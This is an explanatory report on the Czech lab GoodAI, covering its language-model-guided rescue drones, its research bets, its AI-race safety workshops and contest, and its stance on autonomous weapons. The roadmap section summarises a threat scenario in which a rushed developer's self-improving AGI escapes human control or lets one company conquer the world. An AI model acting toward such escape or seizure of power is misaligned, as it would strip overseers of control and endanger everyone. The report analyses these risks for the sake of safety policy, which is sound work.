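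The Prometheus drones use a language model to decide where to go, but not to steer the motors. Rosa explained to a reader that the drone's software turns camera images into a text description and sends it to the model with the goal. The model returns a command such as "take off", "rotate 90 degrees" or "move to" a set of coordinates, and a separate controller on the drone carries it out. This split makes sense because a drone near a wall must correct its course many times a second, faster than a language model can produce commands.

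Satellite positioning is unreliable indoors, so the drone uses SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). It tracks how walls and objects shift in its camera's view, works out its own movement from that, and builds a three-dimensional map as it flies. Glass and other things the camera can miss may be absent from both the map and the description that the language model receives.

The two prototypes of November 2025 could take off, fly indoors, avoid obstacles and land without a pilot. They could also find their charging dock and recharge. Flight times were short, and glass and very narrow corridors still caused trouble. The language model ran in the cloud, so the drones needed a data connection to use it, even though the project promised "no signal" in its slogan. Rosa said the team was working on a smaller model that could run on the drone.

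GoodAI (2026) announced a second prototype in June 2026, which it said could explore and scan a building with no GPS, pilot or signal. GoodAI did not say in the announcement where the language model runs. The introduction on its website describes a model on board each drone, but the roadmap there describes a model in the cloud controlling one real drone, with on-board models planned for the third and last phase of development. The announcement and the roadmap could both be right if the new drone explores with its mapping software alone and needs the cloud only to understand spoken or written orders.

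The swarm is also still a plan. GoodAI has coordinated several drones in simulation and plans to fly several in real buildings in the second phase. The website's account of a swarm searching a burning building comes with an AI-generated concept video. GoodAI has promised to publish performance figures and failures. The most useful figures would be how often a drone completes a search without help and how often it crashes.

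### The bet on new architectures

GoodAI spent its first eight years looking for a new kind of learning system, while OpenAI, Google and others put much of their effort into training ever larger networks on ever more data. Training larger networks worked better, and even GoodAI now builds its agents on language models that other companies trained.

The comparison is closest for Badger, which Rosa's team wanted to learn new tasks while its trained rule stayed fixed. In May 2020, five months after the Badger paper, OpenAI showed that its language model GPT-3 could often do a new task after being given a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This ability came from training a very large network to predict text, rather than from a society of experts like Badger's.

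GoodAI still had good reason to bet on Badger, because a lab with about 30 people could not outspend Google on computers and the big labs were neglecting this approach. The idea also interested other researchers, and in 2022 GoodAI ran a workshop on collective intelligence with Google Research and a Prague university. But the lab never published the comparison with other architectures that Rosa had planned for 2020, so nobody could tell whether Badger needed more money or a different idea.

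Rosa's bet on training AI in games has held up better, though another lab has gained most from it. In November 2025 Keen Software House announced in *DeepMind's SIMA 2 Learns, Plays, and Explores in Space Engineers* (2025) that Google DeepMind had trained and tested an agent, SIMA 2, in the studio's game. SIMA 2 sees only the screen and plays with a virtual keyboard and mouse. According to Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent succeeded at about twice as many tasks as its predecessor across its training games and came close to human players.

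SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, Google's language model. Its developers argue that earlier agents trained from scratch largely failed outside the settings they learned in. Most of SIMA 2's game training came from recordings of people playing. In some sessions, one person gave instructions and another carried them out, so the agent could learn to connect words with actions. Rosa had proposed in 2015 that players of Space Engineers should teach an AI by example, and ten years later people did so as paid participants in another company's research.

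## What did GoodAI promise about safety, and what did it do?

GoodAI did most of its safety work between 2016 and 2018, when it formed a safety team, held workshops and ran a prize contest. Nearly all of this work dealt with how rival AI developers and governments should treat each other. GoodAI published far less about how it would control its own systems.

### The word "safe"

In his first post about the project, in April 2015, Rosa left the risks of general AI to be dealt with "when the time comes". That July he described GoodAI's mission as developing general AI, helping humanity and learning more about the universe. He added that he wanted to get there "as fast as possible". By August 2016 he had put those words into the mission, which did not include the word "safe" in either version.

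In an interview published on 29 January 2017, GoodAI's mission was to "develop safe general artificial intelligence", still as fast as possible. GoodAI had therefore added the word "safe" in the six months after August 2016. Rosa does not seem to have explained the change in public. The most likely reason is that GoodAI was then preparing its AI Roadmap Institute and the General AI Challenge, which both needed outside partners and which it described as ways to speed up the search for safe AI.

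The word "safe" is again missing from GoodAI's mission. In 2026 the lab says its long-term goal is to build general AI that will automate cognitive processes in science, technology, business and other fields. It has not said when or why it dropped "safe". But the wording is a poor guide to the lab's work. In August 2016, when the mission did not mention safety, one of its four working groups was an AI Safety team.

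### The safety team and its roadmaps

Rosa asked the team to find a safe path for GoodAI's technology and to reduce threats to the lab's staff and to humankind. He also asked them to build an alliance of researchers committed to safe development, and to write a "futuristic roadmap" describing the future GoodAI wanted and the steps towards it. In AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* (2016), he called this roadmap a statement of openness that would help other developers trust the lab.

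The closest thing GoodAI published is a diagram with an accompanying article, *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018). It follows an imaginary company, C1, through three scenarios:

- C1 builds AGI with rivals close behind, grows anxious and deploys it before testing it properly. If the system improves itself very quickly, people lose control for good. If it improves more slowly, developers have time to form a safety consortium and regain control.
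- Developers take safety seriously but also want AGI's economic advantages. They either join an international body or work in secret. Secrecy can lead to a conflict between several AGIs or to a monopoly.
- Narrow AI develops into AGI gradually, and companies build up safety rules and trust on the way.

GoodAI concluded that a consortium was one of the keys to avoiding disaster, and that finding reasons for rivals to join remained one of the biggest challenges. The diagram gives no probabilities, so it doesn't help much in deciding which scenario to prepare for. It also falls short of what Rosa had promised, because it describes the choices of an invented company and doesn't commit GoodAI to anything.

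GoodAI founded the AI Roadmap Institute in January 2017 to compare groups' plans for AI in common terms and keep an up-to-date visual summary of them. It called the institute independent, though at least one researcher, Jan Feyereisl, worked for both. The institute held a workshop at GoodAI's Prague office in May 2017 and helped to run another in Tokyo that October. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl et al., 2017), written after the Prague workshop, suggested an "AI safety helpline", where developers could get advice without revealing who they were or what they were building. The anonymity would remove an obstacle, since a company that asks for help may give away its plans. GoodAI has not reported setting up a helpline. It now mentions the institute only as something it once founded, and cites no recent work by it.

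GoodAI's staff also worked with the engineering association IEEE on guidelines for ethical design. Olga Afanasjeva, GoodAI's chief operating officer, helped write up a 2018 meeting on coordination between the great powers (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2020, in *Artificial General Intelligence*).

The largest event was the Human-Level AI Conference in Prague in August 2018. GoodAI and its partners combined three existing academic conferences and added a track for a wider audience. Rosa counted more than 500 attendees and over 40 speakers, and the organisers put nearly 50 talks online. GoodAI's history lists no later edition.

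Afanasjeva told Velinger (2018), in *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence*, that halfway through the conference, more than 40 per cent of survey respondents expected AGI within five to ten years. If they were right, researchers had little time to make it safe. Afanasjeva recommended isolated test environments and emergency shutdown buttons. She thought it more important to teach an AI human values, but did not explain how anyone would check that it had learned them.

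### The contest to solve the AI race

GoodAI used the workshops to design the second round of the General AI Challenge. It first called the round "AI Race Avoidance", but participants in Tokyo argued that competition also makes people focus and brings out the best solutions. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote afterwards that they wanted to guide or manage the race. GoodAI opened the round on 18 January 2018 as "Solving the AI Race".

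Entrants had to address two dangers. Developers might neglect safety or break agreements to use the technology sooner, and a small group might keep the benefits for itself. An entry could be a policy, an analysis, a roadmap or a way of thinking about the problem, with a summary of no more than two pages. By the deadline of 18 May, 194 people from 41 countries had registered and GoodAI had received 59 entries, according to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*. Staff removed the names and drew up a shortlist. A jury that included Rosa then scored each entry from 0 to 3 for impact, feasibility, likely acceptance, ethics and novelty.

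GoodAI originally planned a separate prize, judged by industry leaders, to find out whether businesses would accept the ideas. The results mention only the one jury. This was a loss, because a plan to restrain a race works only if the competitors adopt it.

Three entries won $3,000 each. Kesavan Athimoolam, a freelance AGI researcher, wrote about reducing the problems of the race. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger classified global solutions to the AI safety problem. Ehrik Aldana proposed a theory of international coordination based on the benefits and harms each side expects from AI.

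The runners-up received $2,000 each. David Klimek, a business consultant, proposed a framework for managing risks, and the writer Morris Stuttard and his co-author Anastasia Slabukho proposed a guild of AI engineers. Gordon Worley suggested that AGI developers regulate themselves through a shared organisation, and posted his paper, *Avoiding AGI Races Through Self-Regulation* (2018), that November. He argued that the first group to build AGI would gain such an advantage that everyone had reason to put capability before safety, and that a self-regulatory body might change those incentives. The body would need a way to deter members from leaving, because otherwise a developer could quit once its rivals had slowed down, when it would gain the most from doing so.

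One of the jurors, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, invited the winners to submit papers to a special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*. Turchin and Denkenberger published a paper there in 2019 with Brian Patrick Green. They pointed out that making one AI safe does not stop someone else from building a dangerous one. They sorted the ways to prevent this into four groups: banning AGI, using the first superintelligent AI to block others, having many AIs police each other, and making people part of the AI.

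The jury decided that no entry was a complete solution. Rosa (2018) announced the prizes in *Solving the AI Race finalists* and said the next round would probably focus on measurable targets and test how robust the proposals were. There was no third round, so the contest produced ideas and a few papers but no tested plan.

### Speed and precaution

In *5 Q's for Marek Rosa, Founder of GoodAI*, Rosa argued that general AI could save lives and that every day without it does harm, so his team should work as if the deadline were tomorrow. He also thought humanity faced outside dangers that made the work urgent.

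Rosa's own staff raised the objection that competition gives companies a reason to test less. Afanasjeva and colleagues expected the first AGI to improve so quickly that nobody could catch up with its owner, so a company that spent an extra year on testing might lose everything to one that didn't. Rosa and colleagues accepted that a race could start even among people trying to build transformative AI "as fast as possible to help humanity", which is almost word for word GoodAI's mission of August 2016.

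As a rough calculation, suppose that general AI would prevent all deaths from the day it arrived, an assumption that strongly favours Rosa's side. About 60 million people die each year out of a little over 8 billion, so about 0.7 per cent of the population would die during a year's delay. If a year of extra precautions lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points, it would save more lives than were lost to the delay, even without counting future generations.

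The case for speed therefore depends on the risk being very small, and Rosa believes it is. In GoodAI's *Forbes Interview with Marek Rosa* (2023), he compared the chance of AI killing everyone to that of a meteor doing so, but did not say how he had arrived at this. In the same interview, he said nobody could control GoodAI's agents if there were billions of them, although the agents at the time could not even learn from their mistakes.

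Rosa also rejected the March 2023 open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He called such demands "foolish" and said that building systems and testing them carefully would help, while theoretical articles would not. Working systems do reveal faults that theory misses, but the proposed pause covered only the training of more powerful models, so researchers could have used it to test the ones they had.

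GoodAI's main practical precaution was to test its agents in games. In 2023 the agents were also slow enough for the developers to watch what they did, and Rosa accepted that faster ones could be more dangerous without controls. GoodAI's drones, by contrast, fly in real buildings, where a mistake can injure someone.

### Who could overrule Rosa?

Rosa paid for the lab himself, so he had no investors who might have pushed him to release a product early. If he owns all of GoodAI, there are also no other shareholders to block his decisions or replace him. GoodAI has not named an outside board or ethics committee with power over its research. The contest had independent jurors, but they judged other people's proposals.

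GoodAI's roadmap considers a scenario in which one company, C1, is the only one with AGI. C1 may share the benefits, keep them, conquer the world or leave Earth to explore the universe, depending on what it wants. GoodAI suggested that companies cooperate to address this, but cooperation does not restrain a company head who does not agree to it.

Outside investors might not have made GoodAI more careful. By April 2023 Rosa had put in $12 million to $14 million by his own estimate, and he was seeking another $10 million to $20 million from investors to expand and sell the agents. Investors funding that may care more about sales than safety.

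GoodAI does not appear to have published a safety policy setting out which tests a system must pass and which results would make the lab stop. The ten posts on its blog from March 2025 to August 2026 are about drones, the game AI People and the place of AI in society. Because GoodAI builds on other companies' language models, the most urgent part of a safety policy would be rules for what its drones may do.

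### Autonomous weapons and defence work

In August 2017 Rosa signed an open letter to the United Nations about weapons that choose and attack targets without human control (Future of Life Institute, *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2017). Two weeks later he confirmed that he had signed it and explained his reasons in *My view on the recent call to regulate autonomous weapons* (Rosa, 2017).

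The signatories asked governments to prevent an arms race in these weapons, protect civilians from their misuse and avoid their destabilising effects. The letter does not use the word "ban", but Rosa described it as a call for one. In his view, it opposed only armed robots that decide for themselves "who, or what, to kill", not all military robots.

Cheap, intelligent drones worried him most, because he thought their low price would tempt armies to use them on a large scale. He estimated that an army drone might cost $100, while the United States had spent an average of $2.1 million on each soldier it sent to Afghanistan. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because one small drone cannot do everything a soldier does, but his argument does not depend on the exact figures.

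Eight years later GoodAI announced Prometheus, its own project for swarms of cheap drones. GoodAI calls the project "dual-use by design". The company plans to start with rescue and industrial work, but is open to defence uses that "align with European security and democratic values". It names logistics, including medical logistics, in contested environments as one possible use. It does not mention arming the drones, and says that a human will remain in command by setting the drones' goals and limits.

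Rosa reads the letter as allowing a drone that maps a building for soldiers or brings them medicine, so his signature does not rule out defence work. A Prometheus drone that selected and attacked a person would clearly violate the letter. It is less clear whether a drone would violate it by finding people and sending their positions to someone who decided whether to fire.

The technology makes that limit hard to keep. GoodAI wants the drones to work without a radio signal. If an armed version lost contact inside a building, nobody outside could approve or stop an attack, so the drone would have to wait until it regained contact or make the decision itself. Other manufacturers that license GoodAI's software could also add weapons. GoodAI has not said whether its licences would forbid this, or who would decide whether a customer meets its test of European security and democratic values.

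Rosa has changed his view of how to deal with rivals more than his position on weapons. In 2017 he argued that countries could respect a ban even if others broke it, just as the police fight the mafia without using torture or kidnapping. That November, in *AI Race Avoidance*, Rosa (2017) asked whether a ban was a good idea if enemies might ignore it. In June 2026 GoodAI justified Prometheus by saying that "this technology will exist", and that it would rather Europe built it. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had by then made drones a central part of European defence, though GoodAI does not give the war as its reason. GoodAI's argument may be sound for drones that carry out rescues or deliver supplies, but if applied to weapons it would give every country a reason to join the arms race that Rosa had asked the United Nations to prevent.
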